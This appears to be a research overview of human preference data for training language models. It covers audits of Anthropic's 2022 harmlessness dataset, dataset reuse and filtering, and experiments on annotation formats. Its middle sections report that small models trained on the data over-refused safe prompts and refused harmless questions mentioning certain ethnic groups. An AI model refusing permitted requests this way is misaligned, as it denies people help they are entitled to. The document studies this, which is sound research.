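Researchers reported a specific pay rate for 31.8% of the later tasks, up from 18.1%. They still rarely report basic facts about annotators, and gave any information about political orientation for only 15 of the 2,667 tasks. Papers on subjective topics such as hate speech and bias were no better documented overall, although annotators' backgrounds matter most there. Researchers also gave fewer details when annotators were evaluating a model's output than when they were building a dataset.

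As crowdsourcing fell, the share of tasks done by other specified groups, such as students, experts and hired assistants, rose from 32.2% to 53.1%. This changes whose judgements researchers collect, since a student and a Mechanical Turk worker may well differ in age, education and politics. The figures don't show why researchers made the change, and cost is not an obvious explanation, because crowdsourcing is often cheaper.

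The audit itself relied on a cheaper substitute for human annotation. Twelve people, including some of the researchers, analysed 72 tasks by hand at an estimated cost of €6,300, or about €88 per task. Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro then processed the 2,667 tasks for €8,300, or about €3 each. At the manual rate, the full audit would have cost around €233,000.

The model's average reliability against the final human labels for the 72 tasks was 0.606, compared with 0.585 between two people working independently. But its reliability varied widely across categories. For recruitment, the category behind the crowdsourcing figures, the model matched the human label in only 59% of cases, partly because many papers describe recruitment vaguely.

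A fall this large is probably real, although the exact percentages are uncertain. A constant error rate makes a real change look smaller. For example, if the model recognised 80% of crowdsourced tasks in both periods and wrongly counted 10% of other tasks as crowdsourced, the recorded shares of 46.7% and 25.0% would correspond to true shares of about 52% and 21%. The recorded fall would be misleading if the model made different errors on newer papers, perhaps because researchers had begun to describe recruitment in other terms. The findings on pay, age and gender are more secure.

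Conference rules may not explain the improvement in reporting. In 2022, the main conferences introduced a checklist for responsible research that asks about data and annotation. Reporting was already improving, and it improved more slowly afterwards. Kunilovskaya and colleagues found no evidence that the checklist had a substantial immediate effect.

### What silence leaves open

Kunilovskaya and colleagues caution that missing information doesn't show that a practice was absent. For example, the appendix to the InstructGPT paper gives no pay rate, but OpenAI obviously paid its contractors. Similarly, a company that publishes nothing about its annotators' religion may have recruited a carefully balanced group or may never have considered religion, and a company that doesn't mention cost may still have chosen the cheapest option.

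Saving money on annotation is a weak explanation for why developers disclose so little. A developer already has its instructions and could publish them for almost nothing, as OpenAI did in 2022. Details of pay and nationality may be harder to obtain, because a data vendor often recruits and pays the annotators, and the developer may never have asked who they are.

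## What audits find inside preference datasets

When a developer publishes a preference dataset, outsiders can read the prompts, the candidate answers and the annotators' choices. Researchers have most closely studied the dataset Anthropic collected for its 2022 assistant, partly because many later projects reused it. It holds about 169,000 preference pairs. Nearly three-quarters come from the task in which annotators asked for help, and the rest from one in which they tried to provoke harmful answers.

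### Which values the conversations touch on

In *Value Imprint*, Obi, Pant and colleagues (2024) drew up seven categories of human values from 120 articles, mostly in philosophy and ethics journals. Five researchers then read 6,501 items from Anthropic's dataset and labeled each with the category that seemed dominant.

| Value | Share | Example of what a user wrote about |
|---|---|---|
| Information seeking | 36.96% | Where to get a flu vaccination |
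| Wisdom and knowledge | 30.75% | Which branch of the military is largest |
| Duty and accountability | 9.52% | Wanting to rob a dentist |
| Civility and tolerance | 7.61% | Comparing Latinos to rats |
| Empathy and helpfulness | 6.09% | Feeling anxious around people |
| Well-being and peace | 5.94% | Losing ten pounds quickly |
| Justice, human and animal rights | 3.12% | Buying a slave |

All five researchers separately categorised the same 200 items and agreed closely (Krippendorff's alpha was 0.85). Obi and colleagues conclude that the dataset underrepresents social and civic values, and worry that models trained on it will perform poorly in situations that call for empathy or democratic reasoning.

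A label can describe a conversation's topic without describing what the annotator preferred. In one item, a user asked how to make society less beneficial to women, and the chosen answer suggested changing the definition of "woman". Obi and colleagues point out that this answer is unethical, but the item counts towards civility and tolerance.

The problem is clearer in their second step, in which they trained a classifier on the hand labels and ran it separately on the chosen and rejected answers. Wisdom and knowledge made up 33.84% of the chosen side and 33.71% of the rejected side. Justice and rights made up 1.76% of each.

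Suppose a dataset has 100 pairs, each with one secular and one religious condolence, and annotators pick the secular one 80 times. An audit that looked for religion would find it in 20% of the chosen answers and 80% of the rejected ones. An audit that counted both kinds of condolence as empathy would find empathy in 100% of the chosen answers and 100% of the rejected ones, and would miss the preference.

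The match also has a technical explanation. The classifier read at most 128 tokens of each item. The chosen and rejected versions differ only in the final answer, and *Beyond the Safety Bundle* (Chehbouni, Colaço Carr and colleagues, 2024) counts an average of 155 tokens before it. If the classifier kept the beginning of each text, as such classifiers usually do, it never reached the final answer in many pairs.

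The lack of contrast may still be partly real. Bhatia and colleagues used a method that can tell one stance from another, and they also found almost no contrast on the topics they covered.

*Value Imprint* covers two more datasets, which are even weaker evidence of what annotators rewarded. It classified OpenAI's WebGPT comparisons as 78.17% wisdom and knowledge and 0.04% justice and rights, but it used only the first answer to each question, whether or not that answer had won. Alpaca GPT-4, the other dataset, had only one answer per instruction in the form used. The classifier was also least reliable on empathy and well-being, the categories most relevant to a message about grief.

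The audit is better evidence about coverage. Even there, a small share can be a lot of text, since 1.76% of 169,000 pairs is nearly 3,000. Obi and colleagues acknowledge that whether this is enough depends on how varied those pairs are.

### Choosing between two bad answers

Chehbouni and colleagues sorted by hand a random tenth of the 42,000 conversations whose final answer the dataset marks as the more harmless one.

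| Category | What the winning answer does | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Acceptable | Refuses for safety reasons, or explains why the request is harmful | 11.8% |
| Unhelpful | Produces nonsense, repeats the question or fails to understand it | 44.5% |
| Harmful | Helps with the harmful request or disparages a minority group | 43.7% |

In one pair, a user posing as a detective wanted to frame a homeless man for murder. One answer suggested also accusing him of an earlier killing. The other asked whether the user had any homeless friends to choose from. The dataset records the second answer as the harmless one.

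This doesn't require careless annotators. Their task was to pick the more harmful answer, and the other one became the winner by default. If annotators never make a mistake, the winner is harmful only when both answers are. For a model that gives harmful answers with probability h, independently each time, that happens in h² of the pairs:

h² = 0.437, so h ≈ 0.66

Two answers to the same provocation tend to be similar, so the model's true rate could be lower. It could be as low as 43.7% if both answers were always equally bad.

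According to Bai and colleagues, about 42,000 of the 44,000 comparisons in this part of the data used candidate answers from an early model that Anthropic had not yet trained on preferences. Anthropic used its later, better models mostly for helpfulness comparisons.

The task also gave annotators no reason to favour a thoughtful refusal over gibberish, because neither does any harm. Bai and colleagues noticed the result in their own models, many of which, at an earlier stage of the project, recommended therapy whenever a user expressed any displeasure. The company had hoped for something more like a "hostage negotiator", which would explain why a request was harmful and try to change the user's mind, but the data contained few examples of that. A grieving user would probably have received the same stock advice to seek therapy.

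The exact percentages are uncertain. Chehbouni and colleagues labelled most items only once, and when they labelled 400 a second time, the two labels matched for roughly 70% of them (Cohen's kappa 0.50). Two researchers disagreed, for example, on whether a lukewarm answer about Black Lives Matter was harmful or acceptable. The overall shares barely changed, though, so the finding that few winning answers were good seems reliable.

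In BeaverTails, a later dataset, annotators judged whether each answer in a pair was safe across 14 categories of harm before ranking the two. About 45% of the preferred answers were still harmful, but the safety labels identify them, so a developer can leave them out.

### What three small models learned

Chehbouni and colleagues also trained GPT-2 large, Pythia 2.8B and OPT 2.7B on three versions of Anthropic's data. The first had only the helpfulness pairs, and the second had all the pairs. The third left out every pair whose prompt contained one of 50 identity terms, such as "Muslim" or "older", which removed about 4% of the pairs.

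The researchers first trained each model to imitate the chosen answers, then applied direct preference optimization (DPO), which learns from preference pairs without a separate reward model. They tested the models on XSTest, a set of 250 safe prompts, many of which sound dangerous, and 200 unsafe ones. The table shows the share of answers they counted as refusals.

| Model | Prompts | Helpfulness pairs only | Full dataset | Without identity terms |
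|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 large | Safe | 0.1% | 33.7% | 23.2% |
| | Unsafe | 0.1% | 61.2% | 49.2% |
| Pythia 2.8B | Safe | 0.1% | 16.0% | 17.2% |
| | Unsafe | 1.4% | 44.2% | 39.3% |
| OPT 2.7B | Safe | 0.1% | 26.0% | 21.4% |
| | Unsafe | 1.0% | 62.5% | 59.3% |

The harmlessness pairs taught the models to refuse, including when they shouldn't, but also made them less toxic. On a separate test with toxic text as the prompt, GPT-2's chance of producing at least one toxic continuation in 25 attempts fell from 54% to 16%. Pairs whose preferred answer is harmful can still reduce toxicity, because DPO pushes a model away from the worse of the two answers.

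Chehbouni and colleagues compared groups by inserting each of the 50 identity terms into 25 safe prompts. GPT-2, trained on the full dataset, refused 92% of the prompts that mentioned African Americans and 88% of those that mentioned Hispanic people, but 30% of those with "young" and 20% of those with "older". The researchers suggest that the model learned to associate some groups with harm. "Muslim" and "Jewish" appear more often in the harmlessness data, while "old" and "young" appear more often in the helpfulness data, where the conversations tend to be about topics like cooking and holidays.

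These prompts are all harmless questions about nonsensical discrimination, so 92% is not the refusal rate for ordinary questions that mention African Americans. The comparison between groups is still fair because only the identity term changed.

Removing the pairs with identity terms reduced refusals for nearly every group, which supports the explanation. But GPT-2 also refused fewer unsafe prompts, so part of the change may come from training on less harmlessness data. Comparing this with removing the same number of pairs at random would have separated the two effects.

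The refusal rates need careful reading because the researchers counted refusals by searching for phrases such as "I'm sorry". Pythia answered a question about how to terminate a contract with an apology, a statement that it didn't understand and a request to rephrase. The search counts this as a refusal, although the reply contained no moral objection to ending contracts. On unsafe prompts, such replies make a model look cautious when it has only failed to understand. The word "sorry" appeared in 20% of GPT-2's outputs after training on the full dataset and in 0.1% after training on the helpfulness pairs alone, as one would expect if the model had copied the many winning responses that expressed confusion.

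The researchers chose old models because newer ones have usually had safety training already, which would have made it hard to isolate the effect of this dataset. But the results may not carry over to larger models. Anthropic's own model had 52 billion parameters, and Bai and colleagues found that larger reward models were much better than small ones at handling helpfulness and harmlessness together.

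Anthropic's 2022 method didn't include the imitation step, so its assistant was never trained to imitate the chosen answers, 88% of which were unhelpful or harmful in the harmlessness sample. The experiment is therefore better evidence about what happens when developers reuse the dataset with that step, as is common, than about Anthropic's assistant.

### Looking only at the differences

A newer audit, *What's In My Human Feedback?* (Movva, Milli and colleagues, 2026), avoids the main weakness of *Value Imprint* by examining only how the two answers in each pair differ. It turned each answer into a list of numbers that represents its meaning and subtracted one list from the other. A small neural network then learned 32 recurring patterns in these differences per dataset, about four of which apply to a typical pair. GPT-5 described each pattern in words, and a statistical model estimated how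 much each one changes an answer's chance of being preferred, with length held constant.

The method separates the preferences a dataset can measure, which depend on its candidate answers, from the preferences its annotators express. A developer can therefore check whether the candidate answers differ on a value before paying annotators to judge them.

Two of the seven datasets, PRISM and Community Alignment, show how much the candidate answers matter. Both gave annotators the same instruction, to start conversations about values. PRISM's answers came from 21 models and differ mostly in style, tone and whether the model engages with the question. For Community Alignment, Zhang and colleagues prompted a single model for diverse answers, and these differ more in substance, such as whether they raise social justice.

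In Anthropic's dataset, going along with a violent or illegal request lowers an answer's chance of being preferred by 14 percentage points, and so does expressing uncertainty or deflecting the question. The second result seems to contradict Chehbouni and colleagues, who found many preferred answers that express confusion. But the helpfulness part of the dataset is almost three times as large as the harmlessness part, and annotators probably rejected confused answers there. A model trained on both parts would have to infer from the prompt which kind of answer is preferred, and it may use identity terms as one of the clues.

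Annotators' choices do not necessarily reflect their values. In Community Alignment, mentioning sustainability lowers an answer's chance of winning by 34 points, although 75% of the annotators describe themselves as politically centrist or left-leaning. Movva and colleagues looked at the examples and concluded that sustainability was irrelevant to most of the prompts. A reward model could still learn to penalize mentions of sustainability everywhere, including in answers to people who asked about it.

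The researchers also tested whether correcting labels improves a model. On LMArena, a website where users vote on chatbots' answers, refusing a request lowers an answer's chance of winning by 31 percentage points, often because users prefer the toxic alternative. A reward model trained on these votes picked the safe answer in only 8.9% of a benchmark's safety questions, compared with 25% for random guessing. After the researchers reversed the 1,000 votes that most strongly showed this preference against refusals, the model's score rose to 46.2%, with no measurable loss on other skills. Only the labels changed, so this is direct evidence that a small set of judgements can shift what a reward model favours.

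The method is less useful for finding rare values. Its 32 patterns capture about two-thirds of what an ordinary reward model learns from the same data, and they are unlikely to include a difference that occurs in only a few pairs, such as a prayer in a condolence message.

### Counting wrong labels

Some audits estimate how many recorded preferences are mistakes, and their results differ widely. *Optimal Transport for LLM Reward Modeling from Noisy Preference* (2026) estimates that 39% of the labels in Anthropic's dataset are wrong. *Adaptive Batch-Wise Sample Scheduling for Direct Preference Optimization* (2025) used GPT-4 Turbo to check a random sample from several preference datasets, and the model disagreed with the recorded ranking in only 0.9% of cases.

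The samples differ, which explains some of the gap. GPT-4 Turbo could also see which answer was labelled "chosen", which may have biased its judgments. It still often rated the chosen answers as dishonest or potentially harmful, which fits the hand-labelled results. If both answers are bad, annotators can rank them correctly and the dataset will still label a bad answer "chosen".

The 39% estimate is suspiciously close to the rate at which Anthropic's researchers disagreed with their annotators, about 37%. Nobody has shown that the annotators were wrong in all those cases. The estimate may therefore include sincere minority choices, which a developer would delete by using it to clean the data.

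### Does cost explain the defects?

Anthropic's stated reasons for how it collected data on harm are mostly about research. Bai and colleagues left "harmful" undefined because they wanted to test training methods rather than prescribe a definition, and because they valued diverse data. Their only financial reason was the hope that such data would be good value. They asked annotators to pick the more harmful answer because this helped a separate project on the models' weaknesses, and because some annotators in early trials had found it confusing to provoke harm and then pick the least harmful reply.

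A tight budget is a poor explanation for not flagging pairs in which both answers were bad. A "neither is acceptable" button would have added one click, and even a separate judgement on all 42,000 pairs would have cost about $28,000 at the 2023 list price of $0.67 each.

If only 11.8% of winners are acceptable, a developer needs about 356,000 comparisons to collect 42,000 acceptable winners, at a cost of nearly $240,000. Waiting for a better model or paying people to write good refusals might have been cheaper, but neither is free. Cost could plausibly have played a part, though Bai and colleagues don't say they rejected these options as too expensive.

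## How old preference datasets are reused

The flaws in Anthropic's 2022 dataset still matter because Anthropic's early models aren't the only ones that have learned from it. Anyone can download the dataset and train on it without hiring annotators or signing a contract with a data vendor. Collecting 169,000 new pairs would cost about $113,000 at the 2023 list price of $0.67 per judgement. Newer human data is often unavailable because many contracts forbid the buyer to publish it.

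### Who used Anthropic's dataset

By 2024, people had downloaded the dataset at least 109,200 times from Hugging Face and used it to train more than 156 models, according to Obi and colleagues. Chehbouni and colleagues count more than 200 models and more than 1,000 citations. These are rough measures of influence, because one person can download a dataset many times and a model is counted only if its creator names the training data.

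Chehbouni and colleagues also surveyed 100 of the papers that cite Anthropic's work, chosen by Google Scholar's relevance ranking. Fewer than half were about safety, although Anthropic had collected the data partly to make models harmless. Most used the dataset as a benchmark for training methods or cited the work as background. An algorithm does well on such a benchmark if it learns the recorded choices, even where the response recorded as better is nonsense.

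Half of the papers treated a trade-off between helpfulness and harmlessness as necessary for safety, although Anthropic's researchers had mentioned it as a possible limitation of their data. Some conflict is unavoidable, since a model can't both help a would-be murderer and be harmless. But a model that refuses an innocent question because it mentions an ethnic group is less helpful without being any safer. The ranking favours heavily cited papers, so the survey may not represent everyone who used the data.

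The dataset is still in use. The training data for *Reward Modeling from Natural Language Human Feedback* (2026) includes 9,371 safety pairs that, judging by their name, come from the dataset. *Aligning Large Language Models with Human Feedback* (2026), an overview from October, counts it among the best-known preference datasets.

### How pairs enter a mixture

Developers often combine several old datasets. *Rectifying Shortcut Behaviors in Preference-based Reward Learning* (2025) gives the contents of one such mixture, from the open-source project RLHFlow:

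| Source | Content | Pairs | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| UltraFeedback | Answers graded by GPT-4 | 340,025 | 42.7% |
| UltraInteract | Reasoning tasks | 161,927 | 20.3% |
| Anthropic's helpfulness data | Annotators' choices | 115,396 | 14.5% |
| SHP | Reddit users' reactions | 93,301 | 11.7% |
| HelpSteer | Annotators' ratings | 37,131 | 4.7% |
| PKU-SafeRLHF | Comparisons of safety and helpfulness | 26,874 | 3.4% |
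| Two Distilabel datasets | Conversations judged by GPT-4 | 21,737 | 2.7% |

These shares depend heavily on how developers turn ratings into pairs. UltraFeedback has about 64,000 prompts with four answers each, which yield up to 384,000 pairs, and the RLHFlow mixture appears to use most of them. *When Weak LLMs Speak with Confidence, Preference Alignment Gets Stronger* (2026) describes another version that keeps one pair per prompt. It pairs the highest-scoring answer with a random one of the other three, which leaves 61,100 pairs for training. The open chatbot Zephyr-7B-β was trained on this version. If the RLHFlow mixture had used it too, UltraFeedback's share would have been about 12% instead of 43%, and the share of Anthropic's annotators would have risen from 14% to 22%.

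NVIDIA's HelpSteer series has also been reused. For the first HelpSteer dataset, annotators rated about 37,000 answers for helpfulness, correctness, coherence, complexity and verbosity. *CleanRM* (October 2026) still trains reward models on that dataset and on UltraFeedback. Of the five scales, perhaps only helpfulness would reflect whether an answer takes a mourner's faith into account.

Researchers may keep an old dataset's prompts even when they replace its judgements. *ActiveUltraFeedback* (2026), for example, collects new preference data but takes its main set of prompts from UltraFeedback. If those prompts include no messages from religious mourners, better judgements of the answers won't make up for their absence.

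### Tracing a dataset's ancestors

Many datasets are derived from others in ways their users can't easily see. Two studies from the Shanghai Artificial Intelligence Laboratory used AI agents to trace these connections. *OpenDataArena* (2025) started with 70 leading datasets and found a network of 411, connected by 941 links. *Tracing the Roots* (Li, Shang and colleagues, 2026) started with 83 and found 430 datasets and 971 links.

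In the later study, an agent first reads a dataset's page on Hugging Face and looks for related papers, blog posts and code. Other agents identify the datasets used to build it, ignoring any that these documents only mention. For each link, they record the supporting evidence, their confidence, and how the old data was reused, for example whether it was copied or rewritten. Another agent matches informal names to exact datasets and removes impossible links, such as a source newer than the dataset built from it. People check the links that the agents marked as low confidence. The agents then repeat the process for every source they found, until they reach datasets that predate 2020 or have no known source.

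Li and colleagues then looked for exact duplicates within each dataset. Duplicates made up more than 1% of the items in 17 of the 83 datasets, and 46.48% of those in open-instruct-v1. Its creator had included the self_instruct dataset twice, once directly and once through Alpaca, a dataset derived from it. In a preference dataset, the same mistake would count one annotator's choice twice.

The 83 starting datasets mostly contain instructions with example answers, often for mathematics or code, and developers use them for supervised fine-tuning. Judging by their names, none contains preference pairs, so these percentages do not describe preference data. The datasets can still affect a model's values, since Bhatia and colleagues found that fine-tuning set most of the values in their models.

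New sources of general conversation also seem to be becoming rarer. The network contains 41 general-purpose datasets from 2024 with no known ancestor, but only five from 2025. Part of this drop may be due to the method, because newer datasets have had less time to become popular or be reused in others.

Data for verifiable rewards has an even narrower base. In *RLVR Datasets and Where to Find Them*, Huang, Liu and colleagues (2026) traced more than 99.7% of 1.45 million items to 20 original sources by comparing the text of problems and searching for reworded versions. Having so few sources limits the range of problems, but it need not favour one group's opinions, because the correct answer to a mathematics problem doesn't depend on who was asked. A preference dataset drawn from so few sources would also depend on the views of those sources' annotators.

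Reuse can also make a model's values harder to measure. Li and colleagues found 811 of the 817 questions from TruthfulQA, a test of whether models repeat common misconceptions, in UltraFeedback. A model trained on UltraFeedback may therefore do well on the test partly because it has seen the questions. They found this overlap by comparing texts, but their method for tracing a dataset's ancestry relies on documentation, so it misses any source the dataset's creators did not disclose.

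### Recycling public votes

Some preference data comes from people who never worked as annotators. SHP, a dataset in the RLHFlow mixture, uses reactions from Reddit. In 2022, Anthropic's researchers trained their reward models on comparisons built from Stack Exchange, Reddit and Wikipedia before training them on annotators' choices.

Forum votes are cheap and plentiful, but they don't measure what a developer would ask an annotator to judge. People may vote for a comment because it is funny or fits the forum's views. A religious condolence could do well in one forum and badly in another, and a reward model given only the text of the post and reply would have to average the two results.

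In *Skywork-Reward-V2*, Liu, Zeng and colleagues (2025) compared what reward models learn from different public datasets. They trained a separate model on each of about 40 datasets and tested it on seven benchmarks.

| Training data | Average score |
|---|---|
| Anthropic's harmlessness data | 44.8 |
| HelpSteer | 61.7 |
| 100,000 votes from LMArena | 61.7 |
| HelpSteer2 | 63.6 |
| HelpSteer3 | 68.2 |
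| UltraFeedback | 68.8 |
| All the public datasets together | 68.9 |

The model trained on LMArena votes was the best at predicting votes from the same website, at 69.4%, but it did much worse on average. A reward model trained on votes appears to learn what voters like, which only partly overlaps with the other things the benchmarks test, such as correctness and safety.

The reward model trained on Anthropic's harmlessness data ranked last, agreeing with LMArena voters only 41.9% of the time, below the 50% expected by chance. This is consistent with an audit by Chehbouni and colleagues, which found that most of the preferred answers in that data were unhelpful or harmful.

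### From 40 million public pairs to a reward model

Liu and colleagues at Skywork AI gathered 40 million preference pairs from more than 40 public sources, mainly to train better reward models on old data. One source was Preference 700K, which combines eight datasets and is probably the RLHFlow mixture under another name. If so, some of the choices that Anthropic's annotators made in 2022 entered the Skywork pool. Language models wrote the prompts, the answers or both in over 99% of the pool.

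The researchers gave three reasons for using old pairs, one of which was cost. They had first tried generating new answers to the old prompts, but found that this "does not scale well given our budget constraints". They also wanted to find a method that could handle messy data and to show that existing datasets had untapped value.

The researchers started with 80,000 pairs of answers from an earlier Skywork dataset. AI models wrote notes on each pair, including how controversial it was and what a good answer should contain. Annotators used these notes, search engines and chatbots to decide which answer was better. The researchers then trained a reward model on pairs labelled by AI judges and tested it on the pairs that people had checked.

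The test results determined which pairs to label next. Whenever the reward model chose the wrong answer, the system fetched eight similar pairs from the pool. When it chose correctly with probability p, the number was

8 × (1 - p), rounded up

It fetched four pairs at a probability of 0.6 and only one at 0.95. AI judges labelled the new pairs using similar human-checked examples as references. After eight rounds, the researchers had collected about a million pairs.

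The researchers filtered the remaining pairs automatically, using a "gold" reward model trained only on pairs that people had checked. A pair passed if its recorded winner matched the gold model's choice and the choice of either the AI judges or the best other reward model. The final dataset had 26 million pairs.

This took little human work. Fewer than 20 annotators made 2,000 to 3,000 judgements a week for about nine months, at an estimated $0.10 to $0.70 each. That is roughly 80,000 to 120,000 judgements and at most about $82,000, not counting the AI judges or the unpaid work of some of the researchers. Buying 26 million new judgements at $0.67 each would have cost over $17 million.

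The filtering improved the data. The best reward model trained on the 26 million pairs scored 85.8 on the seven benchmarks, compared with 68.9 for all the public datasets together. In an earlier version of the project, adding 12 million unfiltered pairs brought no improvement, while a model trained on 290,000 filtered pairs beat the best previous open reward model, which was almost nine times as large.

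Human filtering remained essential. In a test of the first round, it raised the average score by 2.3 points, compared with 0.1 for filtering by AI judges alone.

### What a filter can remove

The same process could erase a minority preference. Suppose the pool contains 100 comparisons between a secular and a religious condolence, and the secular one won 60 of them. If the gold reward model and the AI judges always rate the secular answer higher, the filter keeps those 60 pairs and discards the other 40, which makes the data look unanimous.

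Liu and colleagues also trained an experimental reward model on discarded pairs with the winner and loser swapped. In this example, the swap would turn the 40 votes for the religious condolence into votes against it, changing a 60/40 split to 100/0. The experimental model scored even higher on the benchmarks, at 88.6.

Most swaps probably correct errors. In the researchers' check of a random sample, people agreed with 92% of the swapped labels and 86% of the labels the filter had kept. But only about 6% of the pairs were highly controversial, so agreement could be much lower on questions like the condolence one without changing these averages much.

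The annotation process had a similar bias. Liu and colleagues prioritized objective, uncontroversial pairs because many others were too ambiguous, and discarded pairs when annotators couldn't decide. Annotators also followed a written guideline for each pair instead of their own preferences. The team acknowledges that this "may not fully capture minority preferences".

Most public reward models use the same underlying model or very similar training data, so comparing them may not reveal such a loss. This was true of 16 of the 20 highest-scoring models on RewardBench, a standard test.

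### Old data or fresh data

Lambert advises collecting preference pairs on answers from the model being trained or a closely related one. Most of the answers in Anthropic's harmlessness data came from an early model that often produced nonsense. Modern chatbots rarely do, so learning to avoid or prefer nonsense does little to prepare them for the choices they face, such as when a gentle refusal is better than a blunt one.

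Filtered old data can still improve a newer model. Liu and colleagues used their reward model to train Llama 3.1 8B, which raised its average on four tests of general answer quality from 33.2 to 40.9, compared with 40.2 for Meta's own finished version. The study did not compare old pairs with fresh ones bought for the same money, so it doesn't show which is better value.

It is also unclear how much the leading labs depend on old public data. Meta reported in 2023 that for Llama 2 it combined its own comparisons with public datasets, including Anthropic's. More recent documents from Anthropic and OpenAI are too vague about human judgements to show whether those companies do the same. Labs that can afford new data have less reason to reuse old data, but they could be reusing private datasets that outsiders have never seen.

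### Does a value survive reuse?

None of these studies traces a value from an old dataset through a mixture and a filter into a finished model. Chehbouni and colleagues test only the direct effect of Anthropic's dataset on the refusals of three small models. Liu and colleagues follow old preference pairs all the way to a finished model, but they measure the quality of its answers, not the values those answers express.

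A small, old dataset can determine how a model handles a subject that the other sources neglect, though dilution might weaken its overall influence. Even if all of Anthropic's 169,000 pairs had passed Skywork's filter, they would make up only 0.65% of the final data. But if they supplied nearly all the pairs that mention a particular ethnic group, millions of pairs about programming would do little to correct what the model learned about that group.

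Researchers could test this by adding 1,000 pairs to one dataset in a mixture, all favouring religious condolences. They would train one model on the whole mixture, another on a filtered version, and a third on the mixture without the added pairs, then compare how the models respond to grieving users. The 1,000 judgements would cost about $670 at the 2023 list price, so the main expense would be training the models.

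## Experiments that change the question, the answers offered or the people asked

Experiments that collect new judgements can show how annotation choices affect a model, and they can do so more directly than audits of old datasets. Researchers have changed the question annotators answer, the candidate answers and the annotator pool, and in several cases have trained models to measure the effect.

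### Rating answers or comparing them

When a developer has many answers to judge, ratings can be cheaper than pairwise choices. Rating five answers to one prompt takes five judgments, while comparing every pair takes ten. The saving is harmless only if both methods produce the same preferences.

*Peering Through Preferences* (Bansal, Dang and Grover, 2023) compared two ways of collecting feedback on 500 pairs of answers from Alpaca, an early open chatbot. One group of 13 annotators rated each answer from 1 to 7. Another group of 13 chose the better answer in each pair or called the two equal. If the higher-rated answer counts as the winner, the two methods gave the same result for only 40.6% of pairs. Most of the conflicts were mild, with one method giving a tie and the other a winner (45% of pairs). The methods gave opposite winners in 14.2% of pairs.

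Because different people answered the two questions, some of those reversals may only reflect disagreement between annotators. Bansal and colleagues also had both answers rated side by side on the same seven-point scale. These ratings conflicted with the original ones, where each answer was rated separately, for 58% of pairs, so the scale can't explain much of the conflict. Seeing a second answer may change what people notice. In one example, annotators who compared two answers favoured the denser one and found the other dull, while annotators who rated the answers separately marked the dense one down.

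Even the same person may answer the same question differently on another day. For *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026), a study of how chatbots should use what they remember about a user, ten people repeated 75 comparisons after three days. They preferred the same answer both times in 68% of cases. Suppose that each person has a steady preference and picks accordingly with probability p, and ignore ties. Then

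p² + (1 - p)² = 0.68, so p = 0.8

Under these assumptions, one in five recorded choices goes against the annotator's own preference. Slight preferences were especially unstable, so the researchers tested models only on pairs where someone had called one answer "much better".

Ratings have a different weakness, which is that people use the same scale differently. In *Preferences Order, Ratings Anchor* (2026), a study of expert judgements about aesthetics, one expert's average score was 2.30 out of 5 and another's was 3.65. The share of each expert's scores at either end of the scale ranged from 10% to 81%. If one of these experts rated answer A and another rated answer B, the gap could easily come from how they use the scale. The experts' pairwise choices correlated more closely with the group's overall ranking (0.78 to 0.92) than their ratings did (0.71 to 0.87). Closer agreement makes the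 data easier to learn from, but it doesn't prove that pairwise choices reflect what people value more accurately.

Bansal and colleagues also trained one reward model on ratings and another on pairwise choices. They used judgements from GPT-3.5 because their human sample was too small and would have been costly to expand. Each reward model picked the best of 64 answers from Alpaca, and people judged these picks against answers from an OpenAI model of the time. The table shows how far each reward model raised Alpaca's win rate.

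| How people judged the picks | Reward model trained on ratings | Reward model trained on pairwise choices |
|---|---|---|
| Pairwise choices | 5.3 points | 11.2 points |
| Ratings | 5 points | 4.3 points |

Pairwise choices look like much better training data than ratings when people test the results with pairwise choices, but not when they test them with ratings. A developer who uses the same type of question for training and testing could therefore easily conclude that it was the right one. The two reward models also had different budgets, since GPT-3.5's pairwise choices cost $600 and its ratings of roughly the same answers cost $150.

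None of this measures how the question affects a particular value, but an effect is easy to imagine. Someone who finds both condolences kind might rate each 6 out of 7, yet she has to favour one in a pairwise choice without ties. Ratings can also show that both answers are bad, which Anthropic's harmlessness comparisons could not record.

Ali, Zhao and colleagues (2025), in *Operationalizing Pluralistic Values in Large Language Model Alignment Reveals Trade-offs in Safety*, tested how much detail a rating needs. They recruited 1,095 people in the United States and Germany, each of whom rated five answers to gender-related prompts on qualities such as toxicity and emotional awareness. The researchers used DPO to train seven models on the toxicity ratings and had GPT-4o-mini score the toxicity of the models' answers. Training on the original five-point ratings lowered the toxicity score by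 0.242, compared with 0.225 when the researchers merged the ratings into three levels and 0.198 when they merged them into two.

The two-level version left out every neutral rating, so part of its disadvantage may come from having less data. Merging the levels also saved no money, because everyone had already used the five-point scale. The experiment shows what a developer may lose by discarding detail after collecting the ratings, but people who see only two options from the start might answer differently.

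### Offering answers that differ in values

A more detailed scale doesn't help a religious mourner if every answer offered is secular. To find out how often models omit answers that some people would prefer, Zhang and colleagues first measured how much people's preferences vary. The polling company YouGov recruited 15,000 people, with nationally representative samples from the United States, France, Italy, Brazil and India. Each person saw 20 of 60 everyday prompts, such as requests for travel tips or help with writing, and chose the best of four answers.

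For 70% of the prompts, the answers differed along one of two dimensions that the political scientists Ronald Inglehart and Christian Welzel derived from the World Values Survey, a long-running international study:

- Traditional values emphasise religion and established beliefs, while secular-rational values emphasise reason and social change.
- Survival values emphasise economic and physical security, while self-expression values emphasise individual autonomy. Advice about choosing a career, for example, could stress a stable income or personal fulfilment.

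One answer stood at each end of the dimension, a third was balanced, and the fourth was an ordinary answer from Meta's Llama 3.3. On the first dimension, a secular-rational choice counted as 1, a balanced one as 0.5 and a traditional one as 0. The main analysis left out choices of the ordinary Llama answer. A person's score was the average, so someone who made three secular-rational, two balanced and five traditional choices would score

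(3 × 1 + 2 × 0.5 + 5 × 0)/10 = 0.4

In every country, scores clustered around the balanced middle, but a substantial share of people leaned clearly towards each combination of values.

Zhang and colleagues then had 21 leading models answer the same prompts freely. GPT-4o judged whether each answer leaned further towards a value than the balanced answer did. In English, nearly all the models' scores fell on the secular-rational and self-expression side. More than half of the people (59%) were more traditional than every model, more survival-oriented than every model, or both. The models leaned the same way in French, Italian and Portuguese, though less strongly, and some gave more traditional and survival-oriented answers in Hindi.

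People probably differ somewhat less than their scores suggest, because each person saw only about 14 prompts on average across the two dimensions, or roughly seven on each if evenly divided. With so few prompts, someone who picked among the three written answers at random would typically score about 0.15 above or below the middle. The models' scores are steadier because each one covers all the prompts. But chance spreads people's scores in both directions, so it doesn't explain why all the models leaned the same way.

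This uniformity limits what annotators can express. Telling a model to write four diverse answers raised the share of sets containing a traditional answer from 15% to 60% and the share containing a survival-oriented answer from 30% to 53%, although the instruction didn't name any value. Making the model's word choices more random did not reliably help.

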